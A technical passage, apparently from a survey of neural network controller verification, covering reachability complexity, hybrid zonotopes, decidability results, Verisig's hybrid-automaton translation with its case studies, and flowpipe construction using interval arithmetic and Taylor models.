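With the controller 2 − 6·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x), which also has only two hidden neurons, the same plant's next state is 1 − 2|x|. This map stretches both [−1, 0] and [0, 1] over the whole of [−1, 1], so every interval splits again at the next step. There are 2 intervals after one step, 4 after two and more than a trillion after 40, all of them copies of [−1, 1]. A program could easily merge them in one dimension. In higher dimensions, the union of two polyhedra is usually not a polyhedron, and checking whether several polyhedra together cover another one takes a lot of computation.

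If the network has one hidden layer with N neurons and the state has d variables, a polyhedron splits into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) parts in one step, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. For 64 neurons and 4 state variables, the bound is 679,121 parts after one step and about 460 billion after two. Most sets produce far fewer parts, because many neurons' inputs have the same sign throughout a small polyhedron.

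The method gives the reachable states only at the control steps. Between steps, even a linear system can have a reachable set with curved edges. Suppose x₁′ = u₁ and x₂′ = u₂, the control step is 1, and the controller computes u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = 1 − x₁. A state that starts at (a, 0) moves in a straight line to (0, 1 − a). For all a from 0 to 1, these segments fill the region under the curve √x₁ + √x₂ = 1, which no finite union of polyhedra matches exactly.

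### Why a single pass is already hard

Any exact algorithm probably needs exponential time in the worst case, because even one pass through the network is hard to analyse. For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and that every other problem with such certificates can be converted into this one in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

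Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017 in their paper on the solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022) saw no reason to doubt the result, but in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* they found and repaired errors in both halves of the proof.

Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but they gave no bound on how many digits its real-valued entries might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a certificate that records whether each ReLU is active (passes on its input) or inactive (outputs 0). Fixing these states makes the network linear, so the certificate can be checked by solving a linear program. For example, suppose we want to know whether some x in [−1, 1] makes ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) at least 0.5. The certificate "first active, second inactive" reduces the question to −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and −x ≥ 0.5, which x = −0.7 satisfies. A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ possible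 certificates, so trying them all takes exponential time in general but polynomial time if N has a fixed limit.

The other half of the proof converts 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, which must then be restricted to exactly 0 or 1. To do this, Katz and colleagues required the output of ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and ε. This fails because every x in [0, 1] meets the requirement if ε is at most ½. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for instance, the output is 0.

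The term ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals |x − ½|, does work. Sälzer and Lange add up this term over all n variables and, for each clause, subtract ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of x for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − x for each negated one. The result is n/2 if and only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. This network has one hidden layer and one output, so the problem is NP-complete even for networks this shallow. They also show that it stays hard if the weights and biases take only three values, namely zero, a positive number and a negative number.

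With a linear discrete-time plant, K control steps are equivalent to one pass through a network about K times as deep. The certificate then lists the active ReLUs at every step. Reachability within a given number of steps K is therefore decidable, and it is NP-complete if K is written in unary.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A program does not have to list all the polyhedra in a union. A zonotope is the set of points obtained from a centre by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose factors can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that the factors must satisfy. It contains all points

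c + Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ with Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b,

where c is the centre, the columns of Gᶜ and Gᵇ are the continuous and binary generators, and ξᶜ and ξᵇ are their factors. For example, 0.25ξᶜ + 0.75ξᵇ describes the union of [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Each choice of the binary factors gives at most one polyhedron, so m binary factors can encode up to 2ᵐ of them.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this encoding for loops in which both the controller and the plant are recurrent ReLU networks. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive, need a binary factor. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary generator, four continuous generators and three equations.

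Their main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and a sampling time of 0.1 seconds. A network with 4 memory units approximates the carts and one with 8 approximates their controller. The table shows what the unstable ReLUs add to the description of the exact set, and its last column is 2 to the power of the number of unstable ReLUs.

| Step | Unstable ReLUs | Continuous generators | Equations | Polyhedra, at most |
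|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 36 | 27 | 512 |

With this encoding, the hard computation is checking whether a hybrid zonotope intersects the unsafe set. This check requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. The problem is NP-complete in general, and Zhang and Xu's method must solve one such program for every step after the first.

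They can also limit the number of binary factors, but the result may then no longer be exact. The graph of an unstable ReLU over the inputs from α to β consists of two line segments, and the smallest convex set containing them is a triangle with area −αβ/2. Their algorithm ranks all unstable ReLUs by this area, keeps the highest-ranked ones exact and replaces the others with their triangles. In the two-cart example, the computed sets remain exact with a limit of 9, while a limit of 2 gives larger sets that still contain the exact ones.

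Zhang and Xu report no run times, and they list computational efficiency as future work. Five steps with 12 memory units is also a very small problem. The sets are exact for the network that imitates the carts, but not necessarily for the carts themselves. In *Verisig*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) object to replacing a plant with a ReLU network because it is unclear how properties of the approximation carry over to the real plant.

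### Reachability without a horizon

If the horizon is unbounded, one can still compute the exact reachable set at each step, starting from step 0, and stop when a set intersects the target. Reachability is therefore semi-decidable, because this procedure stops after finitely many steps if the target is reachable but runs forever if it is not.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a larger class of plants using Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence of symbols and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Here the sequences encode real numbers in binary, so 2.5 becomes +10.1000…. The automaton reads several numbers in parallel, with their binary points aligned. It can check an addition with finite memory, for example, because it only has to track the carry.

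For every ReLU network N there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the pairs (x, N(x)). If another automaton describes the plant in the same way, an algorithm can combine the two into an automaton for one control step, and chain k copies into an automaton for k steps. It then intersects the result with automata for the initial set and the target, and checks whether the intersection accepts anything. The algorithm runs this check for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each check always finishes. The initial set and the target can be any sets that Büchi automata recognise, including non-polyhedral ones such as the natural numbers.

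These plants include what Schilling and Zimmermann call multi-mode linear maps. Such a plant has finitely many modes, each with its own update x ↦ Ax + Bu + c, and linear inequalities determine the next mode. A simple car model could use a second mode to keep its speed at 0 after braking instead of letting it become negative. All coefficients must be rational. The cart with p′ = v and v′ = u meets this condition for any rational control step, but the docking spacecraft does not, because its exact update contains sines and cosines of the orbital angle, which would have to be rounded first.

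The procedure has a consequence for safety that Schilling and Zimmermann do not spell out. If another procedure could confirm every safe system as safe, even if it ran forever on unsafe ones, then running the two side by side would decide reachability, because one of them would eventually stop. Since reachability is undecidable, safety for all time is not even semi-decidable for these plants. Every sound tool therefore fails to prove some safe systems safe, even if it is allowed to run forever.

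### Sigmoid networks and the exponential function

For sigmoid controllers, nobody knows whether even a single pass is decidable. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The sigmoid contains an exponential, which this language lacks. Whether the language remains decidable with the exponential added has been open since the 1950s.

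Ivanov and colleagues show that questions about sigmoid networks with rational parameters can be written in the extended language, so they are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this conjecture from number theory limits the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. It matters because numerical approximation can show that two such numbers differ but never that they are equal.

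It is not known whether verification is decidable for networks that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic version of ReLU. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that this question is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which is still open.

Ivanov and colleagues can remove the exponentials from a sigmoid network with one hidden layer by substitution. For example, with p = exp(−x₁) and q = exp(−x₂), a neuron that computes 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁ + x₂)) becomes 1/(1 + p²/q), and Tarski's algorithm applies. With a second hidden layer, the exponents contain outputs of other sigmoids, so the substitution no longer works.

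Their theorem assumes that each input ranges over an interval, that the weights are rational, and that certain exponentials are rational, including eᵇ for every hidden neuron's bias b. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption on the parameters mild because arbitrarily small changes to a network can satisfy it. But computers store biases as rational numbers, and e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a stored network with a nonzero bias in its hidden layer, only networks very close to it.

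### Decisions with a tolerance

Most of these difficulties disappear if time is bounded and a small error is acceptable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, consider statements in which every variable ranges over a bounded interval, such as

for all x₀ in [−1, 1] and t in [0, 1]: 1.2 − |Φ(x₀, t)| > 0.

For the one-dimensional example, this means that the state stays below the limit of 1.2 for one time unit. The δ-strengthening replaces "> 0" with "> δ", for a small positive δ. Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is delta-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always correctly answer either that the statement is true or that its δ-strengthening is false. If both answers are correct, the algorithm may give either one.

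The result covers all functions that a computer can approximate to any precision, including the exponential, the sine, solutions of Lipschitz differential equations, and compositions of these. It therefore applies to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh controllers with nonlinear plants, as long as the solutions exist up to the horizon.

For safety, the method can be a simple grid of simulations. Let m be the smallest margin, here the minimum of 1.2 − |Φ(x₀, t)|. If a bound on how fast the flowmap changes is known, a fine enough grid can be chosen to estimate m with an error below δ/2. If the estimate is at least δ/2, then m is positive and the system is safe. Otherwise m is less than δ, so the strengthened statement is false. In the example, m is 0.2, so with δ = 0.1 the answer is "safe".

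Estimating the margin cannot decide safety when a system only touches the unsafe set. If the limit in the example is 1.001, the margin is 0.001 and a sufficiently precise estimate proves safety. If it is 0.999, the margin is −0.001 and a precise estimate proves a violation. But if it is exactly 1, the margin is 0, and every estimate allows both small positive and small negative values, however small δ is. In this example, the margin can be calculated by hand, but no general method is known for determining whether it is 0 when the expression contains nested exponentials.

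An engineer would seldom want to rely on a system with no margin, so a warning about one does little harm. But the tolerance must be smaller than the real margin. In the 2026 docking problem, the spacecraft can start as little as about 0.007 metres per second below its speed limit. With δ = 0.01, the strengthened requirement is false from the start, so an algorithm may give a warning even if the controller is safe.

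Gao and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable in general if either the bounds or the tolerance is dropped. The tolerance alone is not enough for the counter machines, because at every control step before the program stops, its line number differs from the target by at least 1. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore does not change whether the target is reached.

Delta-decidable problems can still be hard. The delta-decision problem is NP-complete for statements that begin with "there exists" and use the exponential and sine, and PSPACE-complete for arbitrary bounded statements with Lipschitz differential equations. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) presents dReal, a solver based on this theory that also produces a proof of each answer. The related tool dReach handles hybrid automata. Ivanov and colleagues note that dReach gives delta-decidability guarantees for sigmoid networks, but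 they use Flow\*, which lacks this guarantee and can handle much larger systems.

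## Converting the controller into a hybrid automaton: Verisig

Flow\* and dReach were designed to analyse hybrid automata, not neural networks. Ivanov and colleagues showed how to turn a sigmoid or tanh network into a hybrid automaton that computes the same function. Their tool, Verisig, combines this automaton with one for the plant, and Flow\* then overapproximates the reachable states of the closed loop.

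### The parts of a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes and finitely many continuous variables. Its state at any moment consists of the current mode and the values of the variables. Four more parts determine how the state changes:

- The flow of a mode is the differential equation that the variables follow in that mode.
- The invariant of a mode is a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.
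- The guard of a jump is the condition under which the automaton may take that jump.
- The reset of a jump assigns new values to the variables.

A guard only permits a jump. The automaton has to jump when staying any longer would break the invariant.

The one-dimensional example is a hybrid automaton with a single mode. Its variables are the state x, the input u and a clock c. The flow is x′ = u, u′ = 0, c′ = 1, and the invariant is c ≤ 0.5. One jump leads from the mode back to itself. Its guard is c = 0.5, and its reset sets u to κ(x) and c to 0. From x = 0.8, u = −0.8 and c = 0, the state falls to 0.4 by the time c reaches 0.5, and the jump then sets u to −0.4.

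Every NNCS fits this pattern, although some plants need several modes. The reset contains the whole network, but hybrid-automaton tools are usually designed for simple resets, such as linear functions. Verisig therefore breaks the network up into linear resets and polynomial flows.

### A neuron as a differential equation

The sigmoid σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) has derivative e⁻ʸ/(1 + e⁻ʸ)². Since 1 − σ(y) equals e⁻ʸ/(1 + e⁻ʸ), this derivative is σ(y)·(1 − σ(y)), which contains no exponential.

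Let z be the input to a neuron's activation function, that is, the weighted sum plus the bias. Define g(t) = σ(zt), where t is an artificial time that has nothing to do with the plant. By the chain rule,

g′ = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = σ(0) = ½.

At t = 1, g equals σ(z), so integrating this equation over one unit of artificial time evaluates the neuron. For tanh, the equation is g′ = z·(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0.

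For z = 0.9, the initial slope is 0.9·0.5·0.5 = 0.225. The solution passes through σ(0.45) ≈ 0.611 at t = 0.5 and reaches σ(0.9) ≈ 0.711 at t = 1. Two straight-line steps of length 0.5 come close to these values. The first gives 0.5 + 0.5·0.225 = 0.6125, where the slope is 0.9·0.6125·0.3875 ≈ 0.214, and the second gives about 0.719.

The equation is useful because a reachability tool can follow it for a whole range of inputs at once. If z can be anything from 0.9 to 1.4, the tool treats it as a variable with z′ = 0. At t = 0, the possible pairs (z, g) form a horizontal line segment at height 0.5. At t = 1, they form the piece of the sigmoid curve from (0.9, 0.711) to (1.4, 0.802).

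### Layers as modes

All neurons in a layer can run their equations at the same time, so each hidden layer needs only one mode. With N neurons per layer, the automaton has the variables z₁, …, z_N and g₁, …, g_N, which every layer reuses, plus the artificial time t and the output u. Ivanov and colleagues count the linear output layer as one of the L layers, so there are L − 1 hidden layers. The automaton works as follows:

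1. It starts in mode q₀ and leaves at once. The jump sets the z variables to the weighted sums for the first hidden layer, every g to ½, and t to 0.
2. In each of the modes q₁, …, q_{L−1}, the g variables follow their equations until t = 1. The next jump computes the following layer's z from the final values of g, then sets every g back to ½ and t to 0.
3. The jump into the last mode, q_L, instead sets u to the weighted sum of the output layer.

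This makes L + 1 modes and 2N variables, not counting t and u. A deeper network needs more modes but no more variables. (As published, the last jump leaves t at 1 although q_L requires t ≤ 0. This looks like an oversight, and resetting t fixes it.)

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the translation with a network that has two inputs, y₁ and y₂, and two hidden neurons:

- z₁ = 0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1
- z₂ = 0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2
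- u = 3σ(z₁) + 5σ(z₂)

Here L = 2 and N = 2, so the automaton has three modes and four variables besides t and u. The table traces the automaton's execution for two inputs.

| Stage | Input (2, 1) | Input (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ on entering q₁ | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| g₁ and g₂ on entering q₁ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| g₁ and g₂ at t = 1 | 0.711 and 0.711 | 0.802 and 0.818 |
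| u on entering q₂ | 5.688 | 6.494 |

All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so these are the smallest and largest outputs for y₁ in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2]. The reachable set for u in q₂ is therefore the interval from about 5.688 to 6.494, the same as the network's range. Ivanov and colleagues prove in general that the two sets are equal, so the translation itself introduces no error.

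### Joining the network to the plant

The combined automaton alternates between the plant and the network. In the plant's mode, a physical clock runs for one control step while u is held constant. The automaton then passes through the network's modes while the plant's variables and the physical clock stay constant. The last jump gives u its new value, and the plant resumes. Artificial time runs from 0 to 1 once for every hidden layer but does not count as physical time, which matches the usual assumption that the network computes its output instantly.

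Because the plant and the network are parts of one automaton, a tool can track which state leads to which input, so it does not have to reduce the controller's output to an interval before passing it to the plant.

Ivanov and colleagues chose Flow\* over dReach because it handles more variables. In the examples they tried, dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables, and a layer of 16 neurons already needs 32. Flow\* handled a few hundred. It encloses the reachable states in Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an error interval.

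### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Mountain Car is a standard test problem for reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to climb the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak, so it first has to back up the left hill to gain momentum. Its position p and velocity v change in discrete steps:

- pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ
- vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015uₖ − 0.0025·cos(3pₖ)

The input lies between −1 and 1, so the engine adds at most 0.0015 to the velocity per step, while the slope can reduce it by up to 0.0025. The model keeps the position within [−1.2, 0.6] and the velocity within [−0.07, 0.07], which adds modes to the plant.

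The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² at each step. By the usual standard, a controller solves the problem if it averages at least 90 points over 100 test runs. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove the stronger claim that the car earns at least 90 points from every starting position in [−0.6, −0.4]. Their controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output.

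The controller's behaviour varies widely with the starting position, so analysing all starting positions together causes large errors. Ivanov and colleagues therefore split the initial set into 13 intervals, each between 0.005 and 0.03 wide. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each and about three hours in total.

For ten of these intervals, it also proved that the car arrives within 100 steps. This alone guarantees at least 90 points, because each step subtracts at most 0.1 points. For the other two, the bounds were 109 and 112 steps, so proving the 90 points also required a bound on the thrust.

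Verisig failed to verify the property on the interval [−0.6, −0.59]. A simulation from −0.6 showed that the property is false there, earning only 88 points. Random testing could easily have passed this controller, since a two-point shortfall in a twentieth of the starting range hardly changes the average.

In the second study, a quadrotor must follow a planned path closely enough to avoid obstacles. The six state variables are the quadrotor's position and velocity relative to the plan. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each input by optimising the predicted motion over a short horizon. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and selects one of eight actions, which combine the extreme values of pitch, roll and thrust.

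The quadrotor starts up to 5 centimetres off the plan in each horizontal direction. Verisig proved that it stays within 0.32 metres of the plan over 30 steps. This took 16 proofs, one for each small square of starting positions. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes, and together they took about seven and a half hours. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the discrete actions. If a computed set contains states in which the controller chooses different actions, the tool has to follow each action separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

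### Scaling with the size of the network

To test larger networks, Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car controllers with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. They measured only how long it took to enclose the network's output for starting positions in [−0.52, −0.5], without closing the loop.

The Verisig paper compares the tool with a mixed-integer linear program solved by Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. This method bounds each sigmoid from above and below by piecewise linear functions and uses one binary variable for each piece. About 100 pieces per neuron gave accuracy similar to Verisig's, so a network with ten layers of 128 neurons needs about 128,000 binary variables.

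Gurobi was faster on small networks and on wide networks with few layers. But its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because Flow\* repeats a similar computation for each layer. The time axis of the charts extends to 5 seconds for layers of 16 neurons and to 1,250 seconds for layers of 128.

Gurobi's times were also erratic. With 64 neurons per layer, it solved the nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer one. Ivanov and colleagues therefore treat its good times with caution, since nobody knows which network will trigger the worst case. Verisig's linear growth is an advantage for deep networks, but the controllers in their two closed-loop studies had only two hidden layers, where Gurobi tended to be faster. Even there, Gurobi could not have replaced Verisig, because a mixed-integer linear program cannot express a nonlinear plant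 exactly.

### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, applied Verisig to a 1/10-scale racing car and then drove the real car with the same controllers. The car has to take a right-angled turn in a hallway. Its neural network receives only distances measured by LiDAR, a laser sensor, and not the car's position or speed. The network sets the steering angle ten times a second, up to 15 degrees left or right.

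The plant model has four variables, namely two coordinates, the speed v and the heading θ:

- x′ = v·cos θ
- y′ = v·sin θ
- v′ = 1.633·(0.2·(16 − 4) − v)
- θ′ = v·tan(δ)/0.45

Here δ is the steering angle, 16 is the constant throttle setting and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. The speed approaches 0.2·(16 − 4) = 2.4 metres per second. A fuller model includes the slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of motion. Ivanov and colleagues set this angle to zero because its formula contains an arctangent, which most hybrid-automaton tools do not support. They found that this made little difference to the predictions at such low speeds.

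The LiDAR is harder to model. The length of a ray is the car's perpendicular distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular. When the car is one metre from a wall, turning a ray from 10 to 12 degrees changes the measurement by less than a centimetre, but turning it from 70 to 72 degrees changes it by 31 centimetres. A small uncertainty in the heading can therefore become a large uncertainty in the network's inputs. Which wall a ray hits also depends on the car's state, so the automaton branches, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

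Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that read 21 rays, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. They tried to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. They divided the strip into 0.5-centimetre pieces, or smaller ones if the proof failed.

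Verisig verified ten of the twelve. The average time per piece ranged from about 1.1 to 6.4 hours, depending on the controller. In the slowest case, the 40 pieces take more than ten days of computing in total, although they can run in parallel.

With 41 rays, Verisig verified all but two of the 100 pieces for a controller with 64 neurons per layer, but did not finish for one with 128 neurons per layer. With 61 rays, it did not finish for either controller. The full sensor has 1,081 rays. Ivanov and colleagues describe the limit as layers of 128 neurons and about 40 rays, but Verisig did not handle both in the same run.

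The number of neurons was a poor predictor of how hard a controller was to verify. Both controllers that Verisig could not verify, and all three that needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres, were trained with DDPG. In simulations, systems whose controllers needed smaller pieces followed very different paths from nearby starting points. A large network that reacts smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

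For the physical tests, Ivanov and colleagues used a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They ran each of the twelve controllers ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The table below groups their results by verification outcome.

| Outcome of verification | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
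|---|---|---|---|
| Verified in 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Verified in 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The ten verified controllers crashed in 36 of 100 runs in the unmodified hallway and in 10 of 100 with the reflective surfaces covered. One controller crashed in all ten of its runs in the unmodified hallway. The proofs apply to a model in which every ray measures the true distance to a wall, so these crashes do not contradict them. When a real ray is reflected away, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. Some reflections remained after the surfaces were covered.

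To check this explanation, Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the turn in simulation. A controller that had no safe runs in the unmodified hallway was then safe in 24% of simulations, while one that had nine safe runs out of ten was safe in 83%. They tried and failed to train controllers that tolerate missing rays.

They also conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance when the real environment resembled the model. The table gives little support for this, because the two unverified controllers did at least as well as the others when the surfaces were covered. The results do suggest that the model is fairly accurate without reflections. In the unmodified hallway, controllers that were easier to verify crashed less often, possibly because they are less sensitive to their inputs in general. But six of the seven controllers in the top row were trained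 with TD3, so the training algorithm may explain the difference instead.

### ReLU controllers

Verisig's translation works because the derivative of the sigmoid is a polynomial in the sigmoid. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a ReLU controller needs a different translation. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network linear, so each pattern of active neurons can become a mode, with a guard that describes the states where the pattern occurs.

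A network with n neurons can therefore need up to 2ⁿ modes. The controller ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) has two neurons and so four on/off patterns, but it needs only two modes. The first neuron is on only for negative x and the second only for positive x, so they are never on together. Both are off only at x = 0, where either mode gives the correct output of 0. Both modes also compute −x, so a translator that detected this could merge them.

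Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) object in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* that translating a ReLU controller into a hybrid automaton in advance is "often prohibitively expensive". One of their controllers has 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Its plant has only four state variables, so the vast majority of these patterns never occur, but the translation still requires finding the ones that do.

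A tool can instead build modes on the fly, creating only those that the current set of states enters. Dutta and colleagues note that it must then handle many mode changes at every step of the computation. Even a network with two neurons can cause this problem, such as one that computes the map 1 − 2|x|. Dutta and colleagues avoid modes altogether by replacing the network with a polynomial and an error bound.

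### What the translation gains and costs

For sigmoid and tanh controllers, Verisig's translation is exact and compact, and it lets engineers reuse tools that already handle nonlinear plants with several modes. But reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable, and Flow\* computes only an overapproximation, so the final result is not exact.

The translation also makes Flow\* integrate the artificial equations from t = 0 to t = 1 for every hidden layer at every control step. This is extra work, because only the values at t = 1 matter and the sigmoid has a simple formula. As a general-purpose tool, Flow\* also doesn't use the fact that the sigmoid is increasing. Ivanov and colleagues noted both problems in their first paper and suggested a specialised tool as future work.

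Huang and colleagues, who developed the competing tool POLAR, write that Verisig inherits the inefficiency of hybrid-automaton analysis and "does not scale beyond very small NNCSs". The Mountain Car times support this criticism, since verifying a plant with two state variables and a controller with 32 hidden neurons took about three hours. The racing-car controllers were larger, but the network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the average verification time, and the car and its LiDAR took up the rest.

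In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) dropped the artificial equations. They approximate each sigmoid or tanh by a Taylor polynomial with an error bound, so the network's modes no longer have any continuous motion. They report that this scales better by an order of magnitude on all four of their test systems, including the racing car, with no loss of precision. If this refers to total running time, faster handling of the network cannot fully explain the racing car's result, because eliminating the network's share of the work, at most 20%, would make the computation at most 1.25 times as fast. Tighter sets might also have made the plant easier to analyse. Verisig 2.0, the tool's successor, likewise passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer.

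## How a flowpipe is built

Verisig combines the network and the plant into a single automaton and gives it to one tool. Most other tools run two computations at every control step, one for the network and one for the plant.

### The loop and its soundness proof

As before, φ(x, s, u) is the state of the plant after time s when it starts at x under the constant input u. Let X̂₀ be the initial set X₀. For each k from 0 to K − 1, the tool does the following:

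1. It computes a set Uₖ that contains the controller's output κ(x) for every x in X̂ₖ.
2. It computes flowpipes that contain φ(x, s, u) for every x in X̂ₖ, every u in Uₖ and every s from 0 to δ.
3. It evaluates the last flowpipe at s = δ. The result, X̂ₖ₊₁, contains φ(x, δ, u) for all these x and u.

Methods for the first task differ mainly in whether Uₖ records which state leads to which input. For the second, tools usually divide the control step into shorter time steps and compute one flowpipe for each.

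*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) states that the union of all these flowpipes contains the reachable set if the first two computations are correct. To prove this, take any initial state x₀ in X₀, and let xₖ be the exact state at time kδ. We show by induction on k that xₖ always lies in X̂ₖ. This holds for k = 0 because X̂₀ is X₀. If xₖ lies in X̂ₖ, then the actual input κ(xₖ) lies in Uₖ, so the flowpipes contain the system's exact motion during the control step, φ(xₖ, s, κ(xₖ)) for every s from 0 to δ. At s = δ the state is xₖ₊₁, so xₖ₊₁ lies in X̂ₖ₊₁.

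The proof does not bound the size of the computed sets, so a tool that returned the whole state space at every step would be sound but useless.

In the POLAR paper, Huang and colleagues prove a stronger property. Their flowpipes are functions of x₀ and time, and for each x₀ the flowpipe's value contains the state reached from that x₀. The same induction works with x₀ fixed throughout. This dependence on x₀ helps keep the sets small because the tool keeps track of which states belong together.

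### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to compute with sets is interval arithmetic, which replaces numbers by ranges:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] extends from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

If we put intervals into a formula and apply these rules, the result contains every value the formula can take. It may also contain many others, because the rules treat each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. For example, if x is in [−1, 1], x − x becomes [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], although it is always 0.

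*Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models* (Chen, 2015), the thesis behind Flow\*, illustrates this dependency problem with x − x² on [−1, 1]. The exact range is [−2, 0.25], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] − [0, 1] = [−2, 1]. Rewriting the formula as x(1 − x) widens the result to [−1, 1] · [0, 2] = [−2, 2].

Splitting the domain tightens the bounds. With four equal pieces, the union of the results for x − x² is [−2, 0.75], and with eight it is [−2, 0.5]. But splitting each variable into eight pieces produces 8⁶ = 262,144 boxes for a plant with six state variables.

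Intervals also handle rounding errors. Suppose a computer keeps six decimal places and multiplies 0.872915 by 7.921103. The exact product is about 6.9144496, which the computer cannot store, so it stores the interval [6.914449, 6.914450]. In general, it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

The soundness proof assumes real numbers, so if the computer rounded each result to the nearest number it can represent, the computed set could miss states that the system reaches. In an unstable system, such an error can also grow. If distances double at every step, an error of 2⁻⁵³, typical of 64-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, becomes 1 after 53 steps. The implementation in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2012) therefore uses intervals guaranteed to contain the exact values, built on MPFR, a library for high-precision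 arithmetic.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f over a domain D is a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in D. The interval is called the remainder, and the highest degree allowed in p is called the order. For example, a Taylor model of order 4 for eˣ on [−1, 1] is

1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + [−0.02266, 0.02266].

Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models to obtain guaranteed bounds on functions. The polynomial in a Taylor model records how a result depends on x, so the dependency problem affects only the remainder and the final range computation.

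Let B(p) be an interval that contains all values of p on the domain. The sum and product of two Taylor models are

- (p, I) + (q, J) = (p + q, I + J)
- (p, I) · (q, J) = (pq − e, B(p)·J + I·B(q) + I·J + B(e)),

where e consists of the terms in pq whose degree exceeds the order. The product rule comes from multiplying out (p + i)(q + j) = pq + pj + iq + ij, with i in I and j in J, and moving the high-degree terms into the remainder.

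As an example, we square 1 + x + [−0.1, 0.1] for x in [−1, 1]. The polynomial part becomes 1 + 2x + x². Since B(1 + x) is [0, 2], the two mixed terms contribute [−0.2, 0.2] each, and the product of the remainders contributes [−0.01, 0.01]. With order 2, the result is 1 + 2x + x² + [−0.41, 0.41]. With order 1, the term x² goes into the remainder as [0, 1], which leaves 1 + 2x + [−0.41, 1.41].

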